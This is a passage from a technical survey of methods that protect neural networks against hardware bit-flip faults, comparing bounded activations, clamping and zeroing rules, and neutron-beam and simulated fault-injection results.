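| VGG16 | 93.57% | 90.28% | 61.63% |
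| ResNet50 | 95.03% | 84.81% | 52.47% |

This fault rate does more damage than it would in floating point. The CIFAR version of VGG16 has about 14.7 million parameters, so this rate flips around 1,400 bits. About 660 of those are integer bits, and flipping one changes a weight by at least 1. In FP32, only about 44 of the flips would hit top exponent bits.

Training the thresholds took 4 minutes for VGG16 and 21 minutes for ResNet50, compared with 60 and 340 minutes for the original training. The following table shows the overhead during inference.

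| Network (CIFAR-10) | Time per run with ReLU | Time per run with FitAct | Extra time | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3.037 ms | 3.175 ms | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| VGG16 | 5.324 ms | 5.600 ms | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| ResNet50 | 9.820 ms | 10.869 ms | 10.7% | 5.3% |

A later comparison found that FitAct had a much smaller advantage over FT-ClipAct, which uses a single threshold per layer. Ahmadilivani (2025), in *Assessment and Enhancement of Hardware Reliability for Deep Neural Networks*, covers ProAct, a third method that Mousavi, Ahmadilivani and colleagues first published in 2024. They reimplemented FT-ClipAct and FitAct and tested all three methods with the same fixed-point format, averaging 500 runs at each fault rate. At a fault rate of 3 × 10^-6, the accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 fell by 3.19 percentage points with FT-ClipAct and 2.61 with FitAct. The difference is about 0.6 points,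 compared with almost 29 in the earlier study.

The discrepancy seems too large to be explained by the two teams' use of different trained networks. Another possible reason is that Ghavami and colleagues tested FT-ClipAct without the search that makes it effective. They describe the earlier methods, including FT-ClipAct, as setting the threshold at the layer's largest observed activation.

The next table gives the total accuracy loss in the later comparison, in percentage points. The figures in brackets are the part of the loss that occurs even without faults, because the thresholds remove some correct activations. CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.

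| Network and dataset | Fault rate | FT-ClipAct | FitAct | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 10^-6 | 7.67 (0.90) | 4.34 (0.78) | 2.52 (0.29) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 10^-6 | 3.19 (1.15) | 2.61 (1.14) | 1.88 (1.00) |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10^-6 | 9.09 (4.69) | 1.53 (0.30) | 1.42 (0.22) |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 3 × 10^-7 | 7.89 (2.40) | 6.31 (0.64) | 5.28 (0.51) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 10^-7 | 6.74 (1.69) | 6.34 (0.83) | 4.40 (0.35) |
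| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 3 × 10^-7 | 12.75 (1.60) | 11.24 (0.03) | 9.37 (0.10) |

Thresholds for individual neurons reduced the damage from faults on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. After subtracting the fault-free loss, FT-ClipAct lost 5.49, 5.05 and 11.15 points in the three networks on CIFAR-100, and FitAct lost slightly more, at 5.67, 5.51 and 11.21 points. FitAct still performed better overall on CIFAR-100 because its thresholds reduced normal accuracy less.

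Ahmadilivani attributes FT-ClipAct's accuracy losses without faults to its slow search, which limited the team to 1,000 images. Using more images might recover some of that accuracy. The table also shows each network at a fault rate where ProAct's accuracy loss stayed below 5% on CIFAR-10 or 10% on CIFAR-100. At the highest rates tested, none of the methods kept accuracy high, because the cut-offs had set so many neurons to 0.

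### Faults in the thresholds

Thresholds are stored numbers too, so their bits can flip. According to Ahmadilivani, giving every neuron its own threshold adds 12.23% to the number of stored parameters in ResNet-50, more than twice the figure from Ghavami and colleagues, who compared total memory use. With that many thresholds, about one in nine random flips would hit one.

A flip that raises a neuron's threshold removes some of its protection, which does no harm unless another fault affects the same neuron. A flip that lowers the threshold makes the neuron output zero on some inputs where it should respond. Neither flip produces a huge value, so a typical threshold fault should do less damage than a flip in a high bit of a weight.

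With one threshold per layer, such faults are much rarer but can be far worse. If the threshold becomes negative, the function returns 0 for every input to that layer. VGG-16 has only 13 of these thresholds, so storing spare copies would take almost no memory.

ProAct combines the two approaches, using one threshold per layer except in the last hidden layer, where every neuron has its own. The team chose this arrangement after studying AlexNet with FitAct's thresholds at a fault rate of 3 × 10^-5. The activations had similar distributions with and without faults in the early layers, but the distributions differed more in later layers. The combination adds only 0.134% to ResNet-50's parameters and 0.014% to VGG-16's.

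The training is different as well. FitAct trains all its thresholds at once, while ProAct trains one layer at a time, from the last to the first. It also uses knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's output probabilities. Here the original ReLU network serves as the model for the version with thresholds. The loss also includes the usual classification error and a penalty on large thresholds. (The smooth function printed for ProAct has the same sign error as FitAct's.)

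ProAct changes both the arrangement and the training of the thresholds, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributes. Part of the benefit probably comes from the training. When the team lowered FitAct's thresholds in AlexNet further, one layer at a time, accuracy under faults improved without reducing fault-free accuracy. Other researchers can examine this question with the *Reliable ReLU Toolbox* on PyPI, which contains the team's versions of all these methods.

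### Other ways to set the limits

A threshold for each channel (output map) lies between the two extremes. Ahmadilivani describes a protection that records the smallest and largest normal value in every channel and replaces NaN and anything outside that range with 0. These limits alone kept the accuracy loss below 4% at fault rates of 10^-4 for AlexNet, 5 × 10^-5 for VGG-11 and 10^-5 for VGG-16. They made the networks up to 11.4% slower.

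The method can also duplicate the most vulnerable channels to correct some errors that are too small for a threshold to detect. If only one of the two copies is within the normal range, the network uses that copy. If both are within range but differ, it uses the smaller value. Duplicating 15% of the channels reduced the remaining accuracy loss by 17% in AlexNet, 38% in VGG-11 and 24% in VGG-16.

All the methods so far need sample data to set the limits before the network goes into use. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object to the overhead of doing this and ask which layers need protection. For language models, they instead set the limits while the model is running.

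Thresholds may be of little use in networks that predict a quantity instead of a class. In *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, Ma and Bloom (2026) tested six such networks, for tasks such as predicting house prices and the remaining life of jet engines. They stored the weights and biases as 8-bit integers and flipped bits in clusters, as a particle strike can do. They measured the extra prediction error over a wide range of fault rates, relative to an unprotected network, so a score of 1 means no benefit. Clipped activations scored 0.98 on average and Ranger scored 0.99.

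Ma and Bloom argue that thresholds mainly help classifiers, because a classifier needs only the right class to score highest, while a predicted quantity depends on the exact size of the activations. The 8-bit format could also explain the result, since it already prevents the huge weights that thresholds catch best. The experiment tested neither classifiers nor floating-point networks, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

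Their own method checks how well each value fits with the others in the same layer. During training, a penalty pushes each layer's activations, and in most layers each neuron's weights, toward combinations of 32 fixed wave-shaped patterns. When the network runs, the method compares each set of values with its best approximation from these patterns. If one value deviates much more than the rest, the method replaces it with an estimate calculated from the others. It can therefore catch a faulty value that is within the normal range but doesn't fit with the others, and it restores some of the lost information instead of setting the value to 0.

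This method averaged 0.71 over the full range of fault rates. At rates up to 1%, its average was 1.11, worse than no protection, although its median was 0.76. Two tasks raised the average, including one where the unprotected network had almost no extra error to reduce. Standard error correction did better at those rates, with a median of 0.49. This method also requires training the network from the start, so unlike a cut-off, it can't protect a network that is already trained.

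## Ranger and the choice between clamping and zeroing

A cut-off built into ReLU acts only where the network has a ReLU. Errors can also arise in the steps between activation functions, and Chen and colleagues designed Ranger, their method for protecting trained networks, to catch those as well. Ranger clamps an out-of-range value to the nearest limit, whereas the ReLU cut-off sets it to zero. Later experiments gave conflicting results about which is better, largely because the teams injected different kinds of faults.

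### Limits between the activation functions

In the earlier max-pooling example, a ReLU limited to 10 is followed by max-pooling, a convolution and a second ReLU limited to 1,000. The correct pooled value is 2, stored in fixed point, and flipping the bit worth 1,024 turns it into 1,026. The flip happens after the first ReLU, so that ReLU's limit doesn't catch the error. The convolution has n filters, and in the simplest case each multiplies the pooled value by 1, producing n wrong values. The second ReLU reduces each from 1,026 to 1,000. If the pooled value were also limited to 10, the result would be n values of 10, much closer to the correct value of 2.

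The limit of 10 is safe to reuse after max-pooling because max-pooling returns one of its inputs, so no correct pooled value can exceed 10. The limit also holds for average pooling, which returns a value between its smallest and largest inputs, and for reshaping, which only rearranges values. A convolution multiplies and adds, so its correct output can lie well outside the range of its inputs, and Ranger sets no limit there.

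The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the network without faults on a sample of training data and record the smallest and largest output of each activation function. Functions with a built-in range, such as tanh, keep that range.
2. Go through the network's operations in order and clamp the output of each activation function to its limits.
3. If the next operation is max-pooling, average pooling or reshaping, clamp its output to the same limits.
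4. If the next operation is a concatenation, which joins the outputs of two branches, clamp its output to the smaller of the two lower limits and the larger of the two upper limits.

The concatenation rule is looser than the others. If one branch has limits of 0 and 10 and the other has 0 and 25, the joined output gets limits of 0 and 25, so a fault at this point can raise a value from the first branch to 20 without exceeding them. As printed, the algorithm also checks only one operation ahead, so it would not limit a reshaping step that comes after pooling. Geissler and colleagues added a limit there when they applied Ranger to a small digit classifier.

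Setting up Ranger takes little work. Chen and colleagues set the upper limit to the largest value they observed on about 20% of the training data. For VGG16, their largest network, recording the limits took about an hour and inserting them took about five minutes.

### Tests on eight networks

Chen and colleagues assumed that error correction protects the main memory, the caches and the processor's registers, so they considered only faults in the circuits that do the arithmetic. In each run they flipped one random bit in the output of one operation. These are neuron faults, which leave the weights correct. They excluded operations in the last layer, where they had found limits ineffective.

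Six of the networks were classifiers, from the digit network LeNet to VGG16 and ResNet-18. The other two, Nvidia's Dave and a model from the driver-assistance company Comma.ai, predict a steering angle from a camera image. The team chose ten inputs per network, all of which the network handled correctly without faults, and injected thousands of flips. Because ten inputs is a small sample, the results cover the range of possible flips better than the range of possible images.

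The team counted any misclassification by a classifier as silent data corruption. For a steering model, they counted angles that were wrong by more than 15, 30, 60 or 120 degrees, and the rates below are averages over these four thresholds.

| Networks and faults | Silent data corruption without Ranger | With Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers, one flip | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Comma.ai steering, one flip | 24.98% | 0.49% |
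| Dave steering, one flip | 20.42% | 7.35% |
| All eight, 16-bit numbers, one flip | 15.11% | 0.93% |
| Two classifiers, two to five flips | 47.55% | 0.87% |
| Both steering models, two to five flips | 58.38% | 6.97% |

All rows except the fourth should refer to 32-bit fixed-point numbers, the team's standard format. The paper's headline figure for steering is a fall from 23.76% to 2.49%, but the two steering rows above give averages of 22.70% and 3.92%. The headline figure matches if a retrained version of Dave replaces the original.

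Ranger did not reduce the accuracy of any network on validation images it had not used to set the limits. It increased the number of arithmetic operations by an average of 0.53%, with increases ranging from 0.1% for VGG16 to 1.6% for the compact classifier SqueezeNet. The average running time on GPUs rose by 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

When several bits flipped at once, the protected classifiers' error rate stayed about level as the number of flips grew, but the protected steering models' error rate rose. Chen and colleagues explain that a steering angle has to be numerically accurate. Ma and Bloom later gave much the same reason why range limits failed in their own prediction tasks.

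### Steering angles and tighter limits

Dave benefited much less from Ranger than the Comma.ai model did. The original Dave calculates its angle in radians with the arctangent function, and Chen and colleagues argue that this step turns small errors into large ones. The function's steep middle seems a better explanation for this than the flat ends they point to. Near zero, an error of 0.27 in the input changes the angle by 15 degrees, and an error of 1 changes it by 45. Errors that small can easily stay within the normal range, where Ranger does not correct them. The flat ends help, because they limit the effect of very large errors.

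The team therefore trained a new version of Dave that outputs the steering angle directly in degrees. It was more accurate than the original, and Ranger protected it better. With Ranger, 4.01% of faults changed the steering angle by more than 120 degrees in the original, compared with 2.23% in the new version.

They also used the new Dave to test tighter limits. The limit for each layer can be a percentile of the observed activations, such as the value that 99.9% of them stay below, instead of the largest one. The next table gives the accuracy without faults, in degrees. The root mean square error gives large errors more weight than the average deviation does.

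| Upper limit | Root mean square error | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Largest observed value | 6.07 | 2.65 |
| 99.9th percentile | 8.57 | 2.88 |
| 99th percentile | 12.37 | 4.08 |
| 98th percentile | 13.94 | 4.88 |

Setting the limit at the 99.9th percentile lowered the rate of steering errors above 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%. Averaged over all four thresholds, the rate was 2.9%, compared with about 4.5% for the looser limit (inferred from the headline average). The average deviation rose by only 9% with the tighter limit, but the root mean square error rose by 41%, which means that the steering became much worse on a small number of frames. Those are probably frames with unusually strong activations, which could include sharp bends. Chen and colleagues call the accuracy loss marginal, but it is a serious drawback for a car, because it is present on every drive and the faults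 are rare.

### Why tanh did poorly in this comparison

Chen and colleagues also tried replacing ReLU with tanh, which Hong and colleagues had tested against corrupted weights, and retrained five of the eight networks to do so. Both methods helped the ReLU networks, but Ranger helped far more. In the two steering models, errors above 120 degrees still occurred in 4.76% to 9.48% of runs with tanh and in at most 0.27% with Ranger. Across all the networks in the comparison, tanh removed 31.54% of silent data corruptions. This average probably includes networks that already used tanh, where the reduction was 0% because the replacement changed nothing.

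The fault model explains most of the gap. Tanh can limit the effect of a corrupted weight, but in these tests a bit flip could also corrupt the output of tanh or of a later pooling step. An activation of 0.5 could become 1,024.5 after tanh, and nothing would reduce it before the next layer used it. The comparison therefore shows that tanh alone is a weak defence against errors in arithmetic circuits, but it is not evidence about how well tanh protects against corrupted memory, which Hong and colleagues studied.

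### Out-of-range values as a warning

A range check can also raise an alarm when it finds an out-of-range value. Geissler and colleagues, a team from Intel and the University of British Columbia, wanted to use this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. They express the risk from each type of fault as

P(failure) × [(1 - P(detection)) + (1 - P(mitigation))] × severity

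and add up the results over all types. The bracket is an approximation that works when both probabilities are close to 1. If each is 0.99, it gives 0.02, and the exact chance that at least one of them fails is 0.0199. The rate of failures depends on the hardware, so the team measured the other three terms.

The detection tests used ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet with FP32 numbers and ImageNet images. Checks at the points where Ranger applies its limits flagged out-of-range values but left them unchanged. For each image, one of the 32 bits in a random weight or intermediate result was flipped. Recall is the share of silent data corruptions that came with an out-of-range value. Precision is the share of warnings that came with a wrong class, excluding runs that produced infinity or NaN.

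| Network and fault | Silent data corruption | Recall | Precision | Corruptions caused by the top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, weight | 1.8% | 0.997 | 0.997 | 99.8% |
| VGG-16, weight | 2.4% | 0.997 | 0.999 | 99.7% |
| AlexNet, weight | 2.2% | 0.989 | 1.0 | 99.5% |
| ResNet-50, neuron | 1.3% | 1.0 | 0.980 | 96.1% |
| VGG-16, neuron | 1.6% | 1.0 | 0.820 | 39.7% |
| AlexNet, neuron | 1.3% | 0.994 | 0.913 | 24.5% |

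Almost no harmful flip escaped the checks. For neuron faults in VGG-16 and AlexNet, more of the warnings came from harmless flips, and flips in the top exponent bit caused a minority of the corruptions. This is probably because the activations are large, reaching 360 in some layers of VGG-16 and 170 in AlexNet. An activation of 100 already has a 1 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit shrinks it. The next exponent bit is 0, and flipping it multiplies the activation by 2^64.

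These precision figures assume that every image has a fault. In use, faults are rare, and most alarms could come from unusual but correct inputs. When Chen and colleagues ran VGG16 without faults on 50,000 validation images, five exceeded the limits. Geissler and colleagues found that 2% of neuron faults in VGG16 push a value out of range. At those rates, if a neuron fault affected one image in a million, there would be about 5,000 false alarms for every real one. Corrupted weights should be easier to recognise, because the same bad weight can trigger the alarm on image after image until the program reloads it.

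### Five replacement rules

Geissler and colleagues then compared five ways to replace an out-of-range value. Two of them, clamping (as in Ranger) and zeroing, were already in use. They designed the other three to restore more of the original pattern in each output map of a convolutional layer.

In the table, T is the upper limit, and the lower limit is 0, as in all their networks. m and M are the smallest and largest values in the affected map. The last two columns show what each rule does to two faulty values, 12 and 48, in an invented map where T = 8 and m = 0.

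| Rule | Replacement for a value x above T | 12 becomes | 48 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping | T | 8 | 8 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaling | T × (x - m) / (M - m) | 2 | 8 |
| Backflip | T if x is below 2T; 2 if x is between 2T and 2^64 × T; 0 if x is larger | 8 | 2 |
| Map averaging | Mean of the values at the same position in the layer's healthy maps | 1.5 | 0.5 |

(For map averaging, the example assumes that the healthy maps average 1.5 and 0.5 at the two positions.)

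Rescaling keeps the order of the faulty values, but one enormous value makes the others almost indistinguishable. If the map also contained 10^37, the rule would shrink both 12 and 48 to practically 0.

Backflip infers the likely bit flip from the faulty activation. Before the fault, the activation was below T. Only a flip in the top exponent bit can multiply a number by more than 2^64, so a value above 2^64 × T must come from such a flip. This means the original was between 0 and 2, and the rule chooses 0. A value just above T probably comes from a small change to an activation that was already close to T, so the rule chooses T. For values in between, several flips are possible, and the rule chooses 2 as a cautious compromise. Strictly, this reasoning applies only to neuron faults. After a weight fault, the faulty activation is a sum of products, and the rule gives a sensible answer only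 if the input that the weight multiplies is around 1.

Map averaging relies on redundancy, since several filters in a layer often respond to similar features. If no healthy map is left, the method sets the faulty values to 0.

To measure mitigation, the team injected one or ten faults at a time, all in the sign and exponent bits. In the unprotected networks, ten weight faults corrupted at least half of the answers, and ten neuron faults corrupted at least 32%.

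Zeroing, Backflip and map averaging all reduced silent data corruption from weight faults to about 1% or less, at least a fiftyfold improvement. Clamping did much worse, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet, and rescaling did better than clamping but worse than the other three. For neuron faults, zeroing and Backflip were the best, with rates below 0.5%. Clamping was also very effective against these faults, except in AlexNet. Map averaging became less reliable with ten neuron faults, and rescaling did worst.

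Zeroing and clamping also require the least computation of the five. Clamping has a small advantage in PyTorch, the software the team used, because it takes one built-in operation and zeroing takes three.

### Infinity and NaN

The figures for silent data corruption leave out runs that produced infinity or NaN. With a single fault, this happened in about 0.3% of runs for ResNet-50 and 3% for the other two networks, and none of the rules lowered these rates by much. With ten weight faults, the rules reduced the rate from 15% to 0.2% in ResNet-50, but it stayed at about 22% in VGG-16 and 26% in AlexNet.

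Larger activations could explain the difference. Flipping the top exponent bit in a weight of 0.01 changes it to 3.4 × 10^36. Multiplying this by an activation of 150 exceeds the largest FP32 number, so the result is infinity before it reaches any activation bound. VGG-16 and AlexNet have layers with activations of that size, while no activation in ResNet-50 went above 45.

Geissler and colleagues checked every layer's output and set a run aside as soon as infinity appeared, even if the next limit would have replaced it with a finite number. Some of these runs might have ended with the right class. All of them count as harmless in the safety case, which assumes that a backup or a repeat of the calculation is available in time. Geissler and colleagues also assume that the simulated faults represent real ones. A 3% chance of having to stop and recover after a fault may be acceptable for a traffic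 camera, but it is harder to accept in a moving car with no second system.

*Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) uses a zeroing rule that tests explicitly for infinity and NaN and replaces them with 0 where they occur. The explicit test catches NaN, which an ordinary comparison would miss.

### Which confusions are dangerous

To assess how severe the errors were, Geissler and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 to recognise 11 classes of objects in traffic-camera pictures. They sorted the classes into vulnerable road users (such as pedestrians and cyclists), other road users (such as cars) and background. They counted an error as dangerous if it put an object in a less vulnerable group, for example by taking a pedestrian for a car or a car for background. They counted the opposite mistake as harmless because it makes a vehicle more cautious, though braking hard for a pedestrian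 who isn't there can also cause a crash.

Weight faults most often made the network predict "car". Most of these mistakes were harmless by this definition, and at most 41% of all corruptions from weight faults were dangerous. Neuron faults most often made it predict "background", which is always dangerous when the object is real, and up to 78% of corruptions from neuron faults were dangerous.

With every rule, the dangerous share of the remaining corruptions was about the same as in the unprotected network or lower. This held even for zeroing, which removes activity from the network and so could have made objects vanish into the background. The most common dangerous confusion from weight faults was a pedestrian classified as a car, and zeroing and Backflip each prevented over 99% of these cases. For neuron faults, they prevented over 91% of the most common dangerous confusions.

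### Why the experiments disagree

Chen and colleagues had considered zeroing and rejected it because of five validation images that exceeded VGG16's limits without any fault. When they set the out-of-range values to 0, the network misclassified three of the five. Clamping did not change the network's accuracy. But Ghavami and colleagues included Ranger in their tests of FitAct and found its clamping almost useless.

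| Test | Faults | Number format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | None, five unusual images | 32-bit fixed point | Zeroing made three of the five wrong |
| Geissler and colleagues | 1 or 10 neuron faults | FP32 | Zeroing best, clamping close behind except in AlexNet |
| Geissler and colleagues | 1 or 10 weight faults | FP32 | Zeroing much better in VGG-16 and AlexNet |
| Ghavami and colleagues | About 47 or more weight faults in VGG16 | 32-bit fixed point | Clamping nearly useless |

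The size of the remaining error explains the first conflict. Let a be the correct activation and T the limit. If a fault pushes the activation above T, clamping leaves an error of T - a and zeroing leaves an error of a. Zeroing is therefore closer to the correct value whenever a is less than half of T, which is usually true when T is the layer's largest normal activation. If the activation exceeds T without a fault, clamping leaves an error of a - T and zeroing still leaves an error of a, so clamping is always closer, usually by a wide margin.

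So the five images show the harm zeroing does without a hardware fault, not how well it repairs faults. Geissler and colleagues could not have seen this harm, because none of their 1,000 test images exceeded a limit without a fault. At the rate Chen and colleagues found, 1,000 images would contain only 0.1 such cases on average.

The error from clamping matters more when many values are wrong at once. Take a layer with T = 100 and typical activations of 5, followed by a 3 × 3 filter whose nine weights are all 0.1. After one neuron fault, clamping leaves an error of 95 in one place, which shifts the filter's sum by 9.5. A corrupted convolutional weight can push a whole map above the limit, so that all nine of the filter's inputs are wrong by 95 and its sum shifts by 85.5. With zeroing, the same two shifts are 0.5 and 4.5, in the other direction. Clamping the whole map also makes its feature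 appear to the next layer at full strength everywhere in the image. Ghavami and colleagues likewise attribute the poor result they got with Ranger to the large positive value it leaves, which continues to spread.

Clamping works less well when the limits are high. Every limit in AlexNet was above 65, and clamping did worse against neuron faults there than in any other network tested. ResNet-50 had much lower limits, and every rule worked well in it.

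For a single neuron fault, the exact replacement value seems to matter little. Chen and colleagues also tried a random value between 0 and the limit. Over 1,000 faults, some wrong answers changed to other wrong answers, but accuracy stayed the same.

The number format accounts for much of the remaining difference, because moderate errors that stay below the limit are much more common in fixed point than in FP32, and neither clamping nor zeroing corrects them. A single such error in an intermediate result did little harm in the tests by Chen and colleagues. In the tests by Ghavami and colleagues, however, even the lowest fault rate, 10^-7, corrupted dozens of VGG16's weights at once, and each wrong weight in a convolutional layer could disturb an entire feature map.

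The comparison may isolate the effect of zeroing versus clamping better than intended. If *FT-ClipAct* was tested without its search for a better threshold, it differed from Ranger mainly in zeroing out-of-range values instead of clamping them. Zeroing kept VGG16 accurate up to a fault rate of about 10^-6, while clamping did so only up to about 10^-7.

Zeroing also mostly did better in later tests on networks that locate objects in images. Syed and colleagues found that it protected the convolutional detectors YOLOv3 and SSD better than clamping did. The two rules did about equally well in DINO-DETR, a transformer-based detector. In a variant called Lite-DETR, the best result came from zeroing after activation functions and clamping after the linear layers inside the attention blocks, which reduced faulty detections caused by neuron faults from 4.5% to 0.5%. This combination may work best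 because 0 is an ordinary output for a ReLU, which returns it for every negative input, but has no special meaning for a linear layer, whose outputs can be positive or negative.

### Weighing the cost of zeroing

Three wrong answers in 50,000 images lower VGG16's accuracy by 0.006 percentage points. This is small compared with the 35% of images that the network misclassifies anyway, but faults are also rare. Suppose that zeroing prevents one more wrong answer per 100 neuron faults than clamping does. Zeroing would then give fewer wrong answers overall only if more than 0.6% of all images had a neuron fault, which is far more than radiation causes on the ground. If errors in arithmetic circuits are the only concern, Chen and colleagues' argument for clamping is sound.

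The calculation is different for weight faults because they last until the weights are reloaded. Suppose that a corrupted weight makes the clamped network wrong on 10% more images than the zeroed one. Zeroing then causes fewer errors overall if the network spends more than 0.06% of its time with such a fault, or about 50 seconds a day. A device that runs for weeks without reloading its weights could exceed this after a single harmful flip. Both estimates are based on only five unusual images, and limits taken from a larger sample would make such images rarer.

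Neither clamping nor zeroing uses any information about the value before the fault. *RangeGuard* describes keeping some of that information for numbers held in memory. The memory stores check bits for each number's range, and if a fault moves the number out of that range, a typical value from the original range replaces it. In one example, a number whose magnitude was below 2 before such a fault would come back as 0.5. This requires changes to the memory controller, while clamping and zeroing need only software.

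Backflip is a software compromise between clamping and zeroing. It clamps values between the limit and twice the limit, because correct activations that exceed the limit probably do so by a small margin. It sets the enormous values that follow a flip in the top exponent bit to 0. Backflip performed as well as zeroing against both kinds of fault in FP32. It should also avoid most of the harm to unusual images, although Geissler and colleagues had no such images to test. Its thresholds would have to be derived again for a fixed-point network, where a flip adds or subtracts a fixed amount instead of multiplying the number.

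## Fault models taken from radiation tests, and comparisons between protections

In most experiments on clamping and zeroing, researchers flipped bits in software, one number at a time. A particle that strikes a working chip can cause other kinds of error, because much of the chip holds no weights or activations. A fault in a scheduler, cache or control circuit can corrupt many results at once.

### What neutrons do to a GPU

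Researchers observe these errors by running a network on a chip inside a particle beam. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) exposed two NVIDIA GPU models to neutrons while the GPUs ran object detectors and a classifier. The beam was hundreds of millions of times as intense as natural radiation at sea level, and the tests were equivalent to over 380,000 years of normal use. The team kept errors below one per 1,000 runs, so each wrong output almost certainly came from a single particle.

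They also irradiated GPUs that were only multiplying matrices, which accounts for 70% to 86% of the operations in these networks. Most errors affected more than one number in the result, either along a row or column, in a rectangular block or scattered. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, and one fault in the circuit that schedules a warp can corrupt the output of all 32 threads.

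Error correction removed mainly the single and line errors, which tend to start in memory, and left the block errors, which do more harm. In the detector YOLOv1, the share of silent errors that changed the detected objects was 8% with error correction off and 61% with it on. Crashes, which a bounded activation function can't prevent, were more common than silent errors in every configuration. Error correction made crashes up to 30% more frequent, because it stops the program when it finds a double bit flip.

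The team studied errors in the GPU's core, not its main memory, so their results apply mostly to neuron faults and much less to weight faults.

A beam test usually reveals only the final output. In the proton test in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026), the researchers had not saved the intermediate values of their small classifier, so they could not reconstruct how either of two output errors had spread. Simulating a chip's circuits signal by signal would show how an error spreads, but Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite an estimate of 480,000 hours for one matrix-multiplication test.

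They instead took error patterns from earlier circuit simulations and injected them into individual GPU instructions while the detector YOLOv3 ran. They used four patterns, which flipped one bit, replaced one result with a random value, or replaced a result in every thread of a warp with either random values or zeros. Mixing all four produced a rate of critical errors (those that change the detections) close to the rate in the beam. Single flips alone gave a rate 3.53 times lower in FP16 and 8.66 times lower in FP32. The match with the beam is not fully independent, because they injected faults only on images that had already produced critical errors in the beam.

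The simulation is also relevant to the choice between clamping and zeroing. In FP32, random values across a warp caused critical errors in 50.1% of injections, while zeros caused them in at most 4.0%. Evidently, YOLOv3 can usually tolerate losing 32 results at once.

These patterns come from particular GPUs and may not fit other chips. The review *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) therefore recommends matching the fault model to the device before applying such results to robot control.

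### ReLU6 against blocks of wrong values

Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, built these patterns into the training of ResNet44, a classifier for small photographs. They made three changes:

1. They replaced ReLU with ReLU6 and trained the network from scratch.
2. They injected errors during training, so that the network could learn to classify images despite them.
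3. They moved the activation function ahead of batch normalisation, so that ReLU6 limits each convolution's output immediately.

The third change matters for the second because ReLU6 limits huge injected errors before they can distort the mean and variance that batch normalisation learns.

Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, simulated faults during both training and testing. During training, they corrupted random blocks in the output of one convolution for 75% of the images, and the maximum size of the errors grew with each of the 100 passes through the data. For testing, they corrupted single values, lines or blocks for every image, and they report the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points.

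| Version of ResNet44 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 18.20 | 16.38 |
| ReLU6 | 10.60 | 13.55 |
| ReLU6 and training with faults | 9.35 | 11.76 |
| ReLU6 and new layer order | 7.73 | 10.48 |
| All three changes | 5.92 | 7.46 |

ReLU6 alone removed 42% of the loss on CIFAR-10 and only 17% on CIFAR-100. These results are much less impressive than those in Hong and colleagues' digit network, where ReLU6 made at least 95% of the vulnerable parameters safe. The two measures differ, but the type of fault probably also contributes to the gap. The injected errors multiply correct values by a random factor far below the 2^128 of a top-bit flip, so there is less excess for ReLU6 to cut off. And when an error covers a whole block, ReLU6 can leave every value in the block at 6.

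When no faults were present, the three changes lowered accuracy only slightly, from 92.23% to 91.31% on CIFAR-10 in the 2025 version and from 69.53% to 69.48% on CIFAR-100 in the 2022 version. Training took about 70 minutes instead of 50.

### The protected network in the beam

The 2025 study added a filter for NaN values, which ReLU6 lets through, and then tested the complete network in a neutron beam. The 50 hours of exposure corresponded to about 570,000 years of natural radiation. The table compares the beam results with the team's instruction-level simulations.

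| Test | Type of evidence | Critical errors with ReLU, as a multiple of those in the protected network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, injected faults | Simulation | 106 |
| CIFAR-100, injected faults | Simulation | 5.9 |
| Pascal GPU | Neutron beam | 3.53 |
| Ampere GPU, error correction off | Neutron beam | 1.19 |
| Ampere GPU, error correction on | Neutron beam | 2.7 |

The protection worked on real hardware, but much less well than the best simulation suggested. The factor of 106 is also imprecise, because it compares 10.65% of 2,000 injections with 0.10%, which is only two failures in the protected network.

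The simulations corrupted only the results of floating-point instructions, while neutrons can strike any part of the GPU core. That could explain much of the gap, but the team did not test this. On the Ampere GPU, the NaN filter increased register use by 16.4%. Without error correction, the protected network had 34.52% more harmless silent errors than the original, which the team attributes to the extra registers.

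Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues list their network's coverage of critical errors as 93.22% when they compare it with other protections, but this figure is how much rarer critical errors were than harmless ones in the protected network. In the same test, the protection prevented 63% of critical errors.

Beam time was limited, so the team irradiated only the original network and the version with every protection. The beam results therefore support the combined protections but cannot show how much ReLU6 contributed.

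### ReLUMax for road scenes

A fixed ceiling of 6 may be too high for one layer and too low for another. Iurada, Cavagnero and colleagues propose ReLUMax in *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024). It records the largest output M that each activation function produces during training. When the trained network runs, ReLUMax sets any output above M to zero, like the cut-off of Hoang and colleagues but without their search for a lower threshold. It stores one number per activation function and, according to the team, adds no running time.

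They tested it on DeepLabV3, a segmentation network, with synthetic street scenes from the GTA5 dataset and real ones from Cityscapes. To simulate faults, they multiplied stripes or blocks of a random layer's output by a random factor. They called an error critical if it changed at least 1% of the pixels or made a class appear or disappear. Mean IoU, the accuracy measure in the table, is the average IoU across all classes.

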